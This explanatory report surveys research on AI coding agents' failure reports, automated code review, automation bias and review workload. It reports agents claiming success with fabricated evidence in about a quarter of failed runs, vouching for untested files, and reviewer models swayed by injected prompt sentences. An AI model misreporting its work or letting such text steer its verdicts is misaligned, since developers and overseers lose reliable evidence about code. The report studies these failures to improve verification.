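An agent can't report an error it hasn't noticed. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, of which 1,184 failed. For each failed run, annotators looked for the error that decided the outcome and the first visible sign of trouble. The deciding error came at a median of step 7 and the first sign at a median of about step 16, in runs with a median length of 27 steps.

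In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing project. At step 2, its command to enter the project's folder failed without an error message. The agent assumed the command had worked and built the whole site in the wrong folder. The first visible error came at step 23, when Git couldn't save the work because the folder wasn't part of any project. In a progress report at step 20, the agent would probably have written that all was well, without leaving out any error it had seen. The pyflow check that ran no tests was similar, but its output contained a warning.

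Zhao, Li and colleagues found that in 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success and made up evidence for it. In 84% of these cases, it started doing so at or after the point from which the run never recovered. The researchers call this fabrication, but they annotated only what the agents wrote, which doesn't establish whether the agents meant to mislead. The models date from 2025, so the rate may be different for current ones.

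In 71% of successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it. A report that listed every corrected mistake would make it hard to find the few facts that still mattered.

### What a checkable report contains

A useful report lets the reader check its main claims without repeating the work. For the shop's corrected rating function, it could look like this:

```
Changed:      average_rating returns None when no review has a score.
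Ran:          pytest tests/test_ratings.py
Result:       5 tests run, 5 passed, 0 skipped.
Version:      The tests ran after the last edit.
Not checked:  The product page in a browser. The full test suite.
Conflict:     AGENTS.md says a missing score is 0 in the database.
              The existing code expects None, so I followed the code.
```

The exact command shows which tests the claim covers. The number of tests matters because "no failures" is also true when no tests ran. The version line guards against a problem that *AgentSWE* found in a report by GPT-5.6 Sol, where the agent vouched for a final file that differed from every version it had run.

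A line in the agent's report on what it didn't check keeps readers from mistaking a narrow test for a broad one. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent tested a plugin with a mock in place of the real application and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. The researchers suggest reporting that the test with the mock passed and that startup in the real application "remains to be checked".

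The last line covers known conflicts and remaining risks, and the Django crash belonged there. A reader can't infer these from a passing test and may not see them in the diff.

The harness could fill in the command, the test counts and the version from its own log, so that only the rest of the report would depend on the model's account. Yang and colleagues warn that penalising only false claims would favour reports that contain very little, so they propose also penalising reports that withdraw or hedge claims the records support. They haven't tested whether better reports change what developers accept. Agents can report conflicts when asked, as they did in Xu and Wu's experiment.

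## How much does an automated reviewer's approval show?

An automated reviewer's approval is good evidence only if the reviewer often catches faults that the tests missed. Few benchmarks measure this directly. In a recent one, the best review agents found about a third of the known defects in merged pull requests. In experiments that also included correct code, reviewers wrongly flagged much of it.

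### What the reviewer receives

A reviewer normally starts from the diff, and review tools often add text about the change. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that PR-Agent puts the pull request's title, branch name and description next to the diff in its prompt, and that CodeRabbit also includes commit messages. Some reviewers can open other files in the repository or run commands. If a tool comments without giving a verdict, developers may treat a review with no serious comments as an approval.

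*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) tested whether reviewers do better when they can see the agent's trajectory, which pull requests don't normally include. The researchers compared 339 agent-written programs with held-out reference versions and derived 882 comments that a good review should include. Reviewers with the diff and the repository made 23.03% of these comments on average. Adding the full trajectory raised this to 25.87%, though it helped in only four of six combinations of coding agent and review harness. Four other ways of presenting the trajectory raised the average by 4.05 to 7.32 percentage points, but even with the best of these, reviewers missed about seven in ten of the expected comments.

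### What an approval adds to passing tests

How much an approval shows depends on the reviewer's detection rate, which is the share of faulty changes it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound changes it flags. Neither rate means much alone, because a reviewer that approves every change has no false alarms and one that rejects every change has perfect detection.

Suppose an agent produces 2,000 changes and half of them are correct. The tests pass 95% of the correct changes and 20% of the wrong ones. Two automated reviewers then look at the changes that passed. Both approve 90% of the correct ones. Reviewer A approves 50% of the wrong ones and reviewer B approves 90% of them. All of these numbers are illustrative:

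| | Correct changes | Wrong changes | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Passed the tests | 950 | 200 | 83% |
| Passed the tests, approved by A | 855 | 100 | 90% |
| Passed the tests, approved by B | 855 | 180 | 83% |

Bayes' rule gives the same result without counting changes. It is simplest with odds, here the number of correct changes for each wrong one:

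```
odds after approval = odds before × (approval rate, correct) / (approval rate, wrong)

Reviewer A:  4.75 × 0.90 / 0.50 = 8.55   (90% correct)
Reviewer B:  4.75 × 0.90 / 0.90 = 4.75   (83% correct)
```

B's approval adds nothing, because B is just as likely to approve a wrong change as a correct one once the tests have passed.

An ordinary benchmark might not reveal the difference between reviewers A and B. A approves 50% of wrong changes whether or not they pass the tests. If B approves 180 of the 200 wrong changes that pass and 320 of the 800 that fail, it also approves 50% of all wrong changes. Both reviewers would have a detection rate of 50% on a random sample of faulty code, but B would mostly be detecting faults that the tests had already caught. In the extreme case, a reviewer only reruns the project's tests, and its approval adds no information to the test results.

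The same numbers show what share of each reviewer's rejections are false alarms. Among changes that passed the tests, A rejects 95 correct ones and 100 wrong ones, so its share is about half. B rejects 95 correct ones and 20 wrong ones, so its share is more than four fifths.

### How many real defects do reviewers find?

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built a review benchmark from SWE-bench Verified. For each bug, they searched the project's history for the pull request that had introduced the faulty code. They kept 174 bugs that they could trace to a single pull request and that a language model judged detectable from the code. Reviewers then examined the pull request that had introduced each bug, and language models judged whether any comment identified it.

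| Reviewer | Known defects found | Comments judged useful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, revising its own review | 33.7% | 17 points below GPT-5.2 |
| GPT-5.2, revising its own review | 33.0% | Highest of the two |
| Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | 78.0% |

Most of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial Google product, were useful suggestions, but the tool missed more than nine in ten of the known defects. A team could therefore hear from its developers that the comments were helpful without learning how many defects the tool misses.

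The 33% detection rate is better than it sounds, because the original checks had missed all of these defects and the projects had merged the pull requests. The two GPT-5 models also found nearly half of the most severe defects (45.8% and 48.8%). The reviewers in the first two rows ran no code, and newer models may do better. However, these bugs have been public for years, so the models may have memorized some of them. Pereira and colleagues also didn't measure false alarms on correct changes.

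Reviewers that look only for security faults have had better results. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) used 265 pairs, each with a vulnerable version of a change and a fixed one. Anthropic's security review harness, running Claude Opus 5.5, completed 260 of the pairs and found 81.5% of their vulnerabilities. When Opus reviewed the same changes without the harness, it found 73.8%. The harness found 31 vulnerabilities that direct review missed, and missed 11 that direct review found.

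The harness also filed an average of 6.2 findings on each fixed version. None matched the vulnerability that the fix had removed, so the harness could distinguish the two versions in that respect. Some of the findings may have been real problems, but the benchmark doesn't measure how many. A project that blocked a merge whenever this harness reported anything would probably block most sound changes.

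Detection also depends on the size and type of change. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), reviewers were less likely to detect bugs in larger diffs and in pull requests that fix a bug. For bug fixes, the odds of detection were 0.521 times those for other pull requests, after adjusting for size and other factors. A reviewer that found half the bugs in other changes would therefore find about 34% in bug fixes. The researchers suggest this is because reviewers concentrate on whether the fix is plausible and pay less attention to what else it breaks.

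Synthetic examples can make reviewers look much better than they are. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) compared five models using F1, a score that combines the share of faults found with the share of comments that are right, where 1 is perfect. The models scored 0.847 on synthetic pull requests and 0.066 on real ones. Part of this drop may come from incomplete reference answers, because a reviewer can lose points on a real pull request for a correct comment that nobody had listed.

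### How much sound code do they flag?

Two experiments used matched pairs of good and bad code to measure how often models accept bad code and how often they reject good code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave models a written requirement and a short Python function and asked whether the function met it. The experiment used more than 700 tasks, each with a correct version and a buggy one. Shahriar and colleagues used 435 vulnerable C and C++ code samples, each with a safe counterpart. In both experiments, the models judged the code without running it.

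The last column applies Bayes' rule to the measured rates, on the assumption that half of the code is sound before the review:

| Experiment | Model | Faulty code flagged | Sound code flagged | Share of approved code that is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen, HumanEval tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 26% | 97% |
| Jin and Chen, MBPP tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 59% | 86% |
| Shahriar and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 63% | 58% |
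| Shahriar and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 90% | 86% | 59% |

On the small functions, an approval was strong evidence that the code was correct, but the reviewer was so strict that it also rejected a lot of good code. On the vulnerabilities, an approval was barely better evidence than a coin toss. GPT-5.2 flagged 90% of the vulnerable code, but also 86% of the safe code.

The tasks probably explain most of the difference. HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short exercises with written requirements, and the bugs are simple faults such as a wrong operator. Shahriar and colleagues' models had no written requirement to check the code against and no access to the rest of the project. The prompt also told them to leave out their reasoning and explain their answer in at most ten words, which may have made them less accurate. A wrong change that has already passed a project's tests probably resembles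 the vulnerabilities more than it resembles a wrong operator in a ten-line function.

Asking an automated reviewer for more detail can make it reject correct code more often. When Jin and Chen asked the older model GPT-4o only for a yes or no, it rejected 26.2% of the correct HumanEval functions. When they also asked it to explain and fix any fault, it rejected 73.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejection rate rose from 26.2% to 36.0%. Both models also accepted buggy code slightly less often with the longer prompt, so the added request mainly made them stricter.

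In almost half of the explanations for these false rejections, the model claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would show it. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement it had made up. *SWR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of reviews in real projects, instead attributes most false alarms to reviewers that lacked context or didn't know the project's conventions.

### Does it help if a different model does the review?

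The shop's agent took "no scores" to mean "no reviews" and fixed only that case. If the same model reviews the patch, it may read the bug report the same way and approve. It would then be like reviewer B, which approves the same wrong changes that the author's own tests miss.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that using a different model as the reviewer may not solve this, because models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. It cites research on test generation in which errors in model-written checks clustered together, while human programmers' errors varied widely. On this view, the reviewer needs a specification from outside the model, so that it can check the code against more than what it infers the code should do.

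The best direct comparison between using one model twice and using two different models is in Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026). Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, and then insert five errors into each. Opus reviewed them in new sessions without the earlier conversation, and so did three models from other companies. When the same model reviewed an item twice, 52% to 62% of the errors found in either review were found in both. When two different models reviewed an item, the overlap was 37% to 46%.

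Less overlap means that a second review adds more:

| Two reviews by | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

This doesn't show that the difference between the models caused the gain. On the 145 errors for which Song had complete data, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 may also have been the better reviewer. Weaker models from another company did no better than Opus reviewing its own work. On the ten pieces of code, though, Opus had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 (40.7% compared with 37.2%).

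Song's data also have problems. Song excluded one set of Opus's reviews because the records might not have been unedited model output, and couldn't verify the others. A program matched the reviews to the planted errors partly by Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 Opus reviews in the main comparison were in English, so it may have undercounted the errors Opus found.

More importantly, Opus was instructed to insert the errors. A model may easily recognise such an error in a later session, whereas a model that writes `if not reviews` because it misread the request would tend to miss that error when reviewing the code. Song's experiment shows that different models notice somewhat different things, but not how often a reviewer shares the misunderstanding that produced the code.

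Song cites broader evidence that models share mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models and found that, on one set of benchmarks, two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, random errors would match a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, so the 60% figure doesn't carry over to code review, but the shared errors are a reason not to treat two approvals as independent.

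Agreement between reviewers isn't by itself evidence that a change is correct. Jarmak gives the example of two graders that pass everything, and so agree 100% of the time however good or bad the work is. Extra reviewers don't always help either, since combining several models didn't improve results in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*.

### Can the description change the verdict?

A pull request's description often comes from the agent that wrote the code, and the previous section showed how often such reports contain unsupported claims. Shahriar and colleagues tested whether text of this kind affects a reviewer. They kept the code the same and changed one or two sentences in the prompt. The table shows the share of vulnerable and safe C and C++ code that two of their eight models flagged:

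| Added to the prompt | Sonnet 4.6: vulnerable | Sonnet 4.6: safe | GPT-5.2: vulnerable | GPT-5.2: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | 63% | 90% | 86% |
| Recognising safe code prevents unnecessary delays | 53% | 49% | 69% | 67% |
| An automated analysis marked the code safe | 61% | 51% | 90% | 89% |
| An automated analysis marked the code vulnerable | 89% | 84% | 81% | 78% |

The sentence about delays lowered detection by about 20 points in both models, although it is true of any project and contains no information about the code. An earlier verdict made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more likely to give the same answer, but GPT-5.2 was less likely to flag code that an earlier analysis had called vulnerable.

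Open-weight models were also less likely to flag code when the prompt attributed it to a principal security engineer than when it attributed it to a new junior developer. The attribution had much less effect on the three commercial models, and GPT-5.2 flagged slightly more of the code attributed to the security engineer.

Across all the models and prompts, for every point that the added text raised or lowered the detection rate, the false-alarm rate moved 0.994 points in the same direction. The text made the models more or less likely to call code vulnerable, but no better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. The researchers also checked nine cases in which the security engineer's name had led GPT-5.2 to flag vulnerable code it had otherwise missed. The model had identified the real problem in only two of them, and its explanation was clearly wrong in another five.

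With the sentence about delays in the prompt, both models approved more code, and their approvals were weaker evidence that the code was safe. If half of the reviewed code is safe, only 52% of the code approved under that prompt is safe, compared with 58% or 59% under the neutral prompt.

A reviewer could reasonably take an earlier result into account. A clean report from a security scanner is some evidence that the code is safe, and a human reviewer would use it. But the developer may then count the same evidence twice, once as a passing scan and again as an approval that relied on the scan. In the Bayes example, approval raises the share of correct changes to 90% only if the reviewer is independent, and a reviewer that follows the earlier result is less independent.

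The message a reviewer is most likely to see, a sentence saying that the code had passed the pre-merge security checks, had a smaller effect on the better models. It lowered Sonnet 4.6's detection rate by only 2.3 points and barely affected GPT-5.2, but it lowered the older LLaMA 3.3's rate from 52% to 29%.

Comments in the code can have similar effects. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that adding comments that declared a program correct or cited an authority made model judges more likely to accept it, as did using longer variable names. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. A review tool can leave out the author's name and the description, but the reviewer may then lose the only statement of what the change is supposed to do. The tool could instead give the reviewer the original request and withhold the agent's account of how well it met that request.

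### Reading the code or running it

A reviewer that only reads the shop's patch has to find the fault by reasoning about the code. One that can run code could call the function with a single customer review that has no score, and see it crash. The developer then doesn't have to trust the reviewer's reasoning, because anyone can repeat the call. False alarms are also easier to dismiss, because the developer can ask for the input that supposedly causes a crash and try it.

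The reviewer still has to think of the right input, and one that shares the author's misreading might not.

Jin and Chen propose running tests to identify false alarms. When a model rejects a function and suggests a fix, their filter runs the original and the fix on the same tests. If the original passes and the tests show no difference between it and the fix, there is reason to doubt the rejection. The filter can't help with missed faults, because a reviewer that approves the code doesn't suggest a fix to compare it with. It also depends on the tests, which may miss a fault that the reviewer found.

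Much of the evidence on automated review comes from reviewers that ran no code or were limited in what they could run. In the vulnerability benchmark, for example, the rules for OpenAI's Codex Security tool prohibited long build and test commands. Good comparisons of the same reviewer with and without the ability to run code are hard to find. The closest so far is Hamdi and colleagues' study, which paired a coder with a separate tester but didn't isolate the effect of running code.

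### The case for automated review

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace human inspection altogether. An agent can read the whole file, the tests, the project's documentation and the history of every changed function, while a person often reads only the diff. It can also write a fix, run the tests on it and work at any hour without getting tired. These capabilities are real advantages, but the detection rates above are a better guide to what automated reviewers have achieved. Pereira and colleagues conclude from their own rates that agents should assist human reviewers rather than decide what to merge.

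A reviewer can be worth using even when its approval is weak evidence. If it finds a third of the defects that a project would otherwise merge, somebody can fix them before they reach users. Shahriar and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 4.6 discovered 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, 14 of them severe. That count leaves out the false reports that somebody had to read to find them. Review by a model can also be cheap. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 at less than a third of the cost.

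Automated reviewers can catch far more problems when asked specific questions. In Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*, five models wrote code with ten common weaknesses that appear only in a running service, then reviewed their own work. In one case, a program retried failed requests after fixed delays, so a thousand clients would all retry at the same moment and overload the server again. The models called the logic sound. When asked what would happen with a thousand clients, they explained the problem and suggested random delays. Over 3,000 trials, the models caught 13% of the weaknesses in an open review and all of them when asked directly.

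So the models missed these faults even though they had the knowledge to explain them. But each question pointed at the fault, so the 100% is not a realistic detection rate. Somebody had to know that clients might retry together before asking about it. The blog post also doesn't report how the models answered the same questions about code without the weakness, and Jin and Chen's results suggest that a leading question would cause some false alarms.

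A checklist can supply such questions even when nobody knows where the fault is. *Beyond Blind Spots* (2025) describes such a checklist for programs in COBOL, an old language still common in banking. Experts identified more than 30 types of error that model judges tended to overlook, and a simple program adds hints about the relevant ones to the judge's prompt. For the shop, the checklist could include "What happens when every optional value is missing?" This question applies to many functions and would have led the reviewer to the crash.

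*The Specification as Quality Gate* cites a company trial in which basing reviews on human-written specifications raised developers' adoption of the suggestions by 90.9% compared with an ordinary model reviewer. Developers may accept suggestions that are harmless or wrong, so higher adoption doesn't show that the suggestions were correct.

Companies that sell review tools choose which figures to publish, so a buyer should treat those figures as claims by an interested party. A figure for accepted or useful comments, even if accurate, may give little evidence about missed faults, as the results for Gemini Code Assist show. To interpret a detection rate, a buyer also needs the false-alarm rate, and both should come from changes that had already passed the tests.

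A team can measure this on its own code with Pereira and colleagues' method, which works for any project with a good history. The team finds bugs that reached users, traces them to the pull requests that introduced them, and has the tool review those pull requests together with some that caused no trouble. The sample needs enough faulty changes. Jarmak gives an example in which a random sample of 100 items contains only two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Deliberately including more faulty changes solves that problem, but the team then has to adjust for how rare they are in ordinary work before it calculates how much an approval shows.

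## Why do people accept changes they have not checked?

Agents produce changes faster than people can review them. When an automated reviewer has already commented, people also tend to focus on the code it commented on and miss faults elsewhere. The evidence that reviewers have too much to review is stronger than the evidence that they trust AI too much. On GitHub, people took part in reviewing agents' pull requests about as often as they did for human-written ones in the same projects.

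### Two kinds of automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the tool didn't flag it, and commission errors, where a person accepts something the tool got wrong.

Suppose an automated reviewer reads the shop's faulty rating patch and suggests only a clearer variable name. If the developer renames the variable and approves the patch, assuming that the tool would have flagged a crash, that is an omission error. It would be a commission error if the tool had written "This handles every product without scores" and the developer had approved the patch for that reason.

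A developer surveyed for *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) worried about omission errors, because reviewers might assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it." *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives a hypothetical commission error, in which a tool links a small interface change to an unrelated issue and the change's author accepts the link without checking it. Other tools then summarise the change and choose its reviewers based on the wrong issue.

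A more accurate tool makes fewer false statements, but it may also make people less inclined to look for what it missed.

### What happens when reviewers start from a model's comments

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers, who had a median of ten years' programming experience. The researchers planted 48 faults in 12 small Java and Python programs and analysed 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In the first, reviewers had no existing review to work from. In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT, which then used GPT-4. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted fault, which the researchers had written but presented as automatic.

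| | No review supplied | ChatGPT's review | Review listing every planted fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time taken (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers given ChatGPT's reviews wrote longer final reviews but didn't find more of the planted faults. The extra problems they reported were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated their average severity at 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.2 for the planted faults. The differences in the developers' review time and confidence were not statistically significant.

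ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted faults on average. If developers had searched as thoroughly as they did without help, and what they found was unrelated to what ChatGPT found, they would have ended up with about 71%. They ended up with 50%, which suggests that they searched less. But if ChatGPT found only the faults that most people find anyway, we would expect 50% even if developers searched just as hard.

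The locations of developers' comments are better evidence of an omission effect. Developers who started from nothing together commented on 484 different lines, while those who started from ChatGPT's review commented on 371. Tufano and colleagues therefore recommend showing developers the automated review only after they have finished their own. Developers may dislike that order. In a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, described in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), they generally preferred to see the model's review first, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

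The experiment provides little evidence about commission errors, because many of the ChatGPT-reported problems that developers kept (89% of the total) were probably real. Developers also reject many review tool comments in ordinary work. In *Automated Code Review In Practice*, they closed 26.2% of them without acting on them.

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept proposed code revisions, some of which were incorrect. They varied how complex the code was and whether a label named a human or an AI as the author. According to a summary in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, but the label had no statistically supported effect. This is consistent with people accepting wrong changes because they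 are hard to check, whoever wrote them.

Participants in such experiments don't own the code and lose nothing by accepting a bad change. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its experiment, since developers may be more careful when a real project is at risk. They may also be less careful at work, where other pull requests are waiting.

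### More changes than reviewers can read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, each active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

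| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while its number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The pull requests were also longer. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers probably didn't double their reading, since that would likely have led them to comment on more pull requests. But an approval without comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code, because a reviewer may have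 nothing to add to a good change.

Reviewers had too much AI-written code to review it all, but they seem to have been at least as careful with what they did review as with other code. This suggests that they didn't simply trust AI too much. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-authored were about as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a similar result from Zhong, Noei and colleagues, who analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code.

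Some of the decline in human review came from company policy rather than from reviewers neglecting to look. Late in the period, the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. It also paid for unlimited use of AI tools and strongly encouraged employees to use them, so the decline was probably larger there than at most companies.

### What a flat revert rate can show

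As human review declined at this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) stayed flat or fell slightly. The share that developers merged also changed little, from 91% to 85%. The flat revert rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers would have had to undo many changes if a wave of them had broken the product. It is also possible that the reviews the company gave up had been catching few faults.

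But developers revert a change only if they notice that it is bad and decide to remove all of it. If a customer reported that the shop's rating page still crashed for products with only comments, a developer would probably move one line in the function, and the company would record that as a bug fix rather than a revert.

Suppose 5% of changes contain a fault and developers revert one in ten of those, or 0.5% of all changes. If weaker review raised the share of faulty changes to 7%, developers would revert 0.7%. Faults would be 40% more common, but the revert rate would rise by only 0.2 percentage points, and even that rise would disappear if developers started fixing more of the faulty changes instead of reverting them. The number of faults can also grow while the revert rate stays flat. With 3.1 times as many changes and the same share of faulty ones, users encounter 3.1 times as many faults.

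Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew faster than pull requests overall, by an estimated 2.6 times compared with 1.8 times. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixed old bugs or new ones. They found no clear sign that developers were especially likely to open a bug fix within two weeks of an AI-authored change. But they checked only fixes by the same developer in the same repository, and they couldn't tell whether a fix touched the same code as the AI-authored change. They say they can't rule out a loss of quality.

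A survey by New Relic, which sells software for monitoring running programs, suggests that problems often appear after review. According to Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code*, technology leaders rated AI-written code above their own staff's at review, yet a large majority of their organisations had at least one failure tied to such code in the past six months. New Relic benefits from that conclusion, and a count of organisations with at least one failure is weak evidence of how often such code fails. The survey still illustrates why a team should count incidents and later fixes as well as reverts.

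### How often do people approve agents' changes without comment?

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by AI tools, and 16% were reviewed by at least one person.

Those figures are much less alarming given how rarely people review human-written pull requests. In projects that had both kinds, a person took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones. But about 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human ones. The lack of a recorded review also doesn't prove that nobody read the changes, since a developer working alone may read and merge an agent's changes without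 leaving a review.

Projects don't seem to accept agents' work more readily than people's. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that projects accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of human ones, and that most of both kinds needed no revision.

Reviewers may become less careful with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, mostly from 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first tenth of reviews and the last. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

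Yu, Jia and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, where people look less closely after many uneventful reviews. They argue that reviewers whose trust was justified would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly. That argument is weak, because someone with good reason to trust an agent would sensibly spend less time on its work, and better code gives a reviewer less to comment on. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers did not directly measure whether the agents' code improved. Approval followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar, which is some evidence that better agents are not the whole explanation. But reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent.

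However, developers say they are stricter with AI-authored changes than with human ones. In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners, 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving an AI-authored pull request than a human one. If some uncertainty remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-authored change, compared with 19.4% for a human one. Developers may sincerely hold these standards but lack the time to apply them to every change.

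### When is it reasonable not to read a change?

Reading every change is not always a good use of time. Reading is worthwhile when the expected saving is greater than its cost:

```
chance of a fault × chance the reader finds it × cost if it ships  >  cost of reading
```

A team could sensibly merge an agent's spelling correction to a help page unread and still insist on a careful review of a change to the payment code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer has a 50% chance of finding a fault in either change. If the spelling correction has a 1% chance of a fault that would take 30 minutes to repair later, reviewing it saves an average of nine seconds. If the payment change has a 5% chance of a fault that would cause 40 hours of damage if it shipped, reviewing it saves an average of one hour.

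The size of the diff is a poor guide to this risk. Changing the shop's free-shipping threshold from 100 to 50 means editing only one line, but it affects what many customers pay. The agent's own description is also an unreliable way to sort changes by risk, because these descriptions often contain unsupported claims.

A team that decides not to read certain changes should record them as automatically approved. If a person clicks "approve" without looking, colleagues may later assume somebody understood the code. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which pull requests can skip human review and tracking which code people no longer read. Even if each unread change is low-risk, a hundred of them can leave a team with a program that nobody knows well.

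### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Smaller changes are easier to read, but agents tend to write long ones. *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified are consistently longer than the reference patches. But splitting a change may not help people find more defects. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) reports a controlled experiment in which reviewers of split changes reported fewer false problems but found no more defects. Singh and colleagues' result suggests that simplifying code could do more to stop people accepting wrong changes than splitting the same complicated code.

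Wang, Yang and colleagues argue that agents should also produce evidence people can check. They define an agent's verifiability as how often a person judges its output correctly. By that measure, an agent could write better code yet become less verifiable because its mistakes are harder to spot. They suggest previews and interactive summaries rather than tests written by the agent, which would need checking too. For the shop, the agent could supply a preview of the rating page for three products: one with no reviews, one with only a comment, and one with scores. A reviewer who opened the second page would see the crash without working it out from the code.

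This is a proposal, and they report no experiment on whether it improves reviewers' decisions. Reviewers can miss faults even when they can run the code. Tufano and colleagues' participants could run every program and its tests, but in the 48 reviews done without the complete list of faults, they found all the planted ones only 12 times. A preview could help more because it already shows particular cases, although the agent may have left out the one that matters.

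The calculation above supports matching review effort to risk, but none of these studies measured whether doing so catches more faults. This approach depends on identifying the risky changes correctly and leaving reviewers enough time for them. Jarmak adds that a review is an effective gate only if a rejection stops the change. Some systems record the rejection but let the change proceed.

A team can measure whether reviewers are paying attention by seeding faults. It occasionally adds a known fault to a pull request, blocks the pull request from merging, and records whether the reviewer finds the fault. Tufano and colleagues used the same method in their experiment, but none of these studies tried it in a team's daily work. The team would need many trials before judging any reviewer. If a reviewer finds 12 of 20 seeded faults, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be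 from about 36% to 81%. The faults should also resemble the ones agents really make, such as a misread requirement.

Yu, Jia and colleagues suggest flagging reviewers who approve many agent changes in a row. This takes less work than seeding changes with deliberate faults, but a long run of approvals could come from a careless reviewer or from a careful one who received good code. Seeded faults can distinguish the two because the team knows those changes should not pass.

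## How does undisclosed human help distort a reported result?

Undisclosed human help makes an agent look better at working alone than it is, and can put it above a more capable agent in a ranking. On one public leaderboard, developers supplied answers to their agents through the harness. Other help, such as a hint during a run, may leave no trace in the score or the finished code. Nobody knows how common undisclosed help is, because the known cases come from a few investigations rather than a survey.

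### When people help

Every agent depends on people to some extent, because somebody has to write the harness, set up the machine and choose the task. A report becomes misleading when it credits the agent with something a person did. The table shows when this can happen, using the online shop as an example:

| When help enters | Example | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tasks | The team drops the rating bug from its list after the agent fails to fix it | The failure disappears from the total |
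| Preparing the harness | AGENTS.md contains the line "check for missing scores after the filter" | The agent has the answer before it starts |
| During the run | A developer types a hint or repairs a broken test database | A run that would have failed may succeed |
| Editing the output | A developer moves one line of the patch before grading it | The agent gets credit for a person's fix |
| Choosing the run | The agent tries five times and the team reports the attempt that passed | Four failures disappear |
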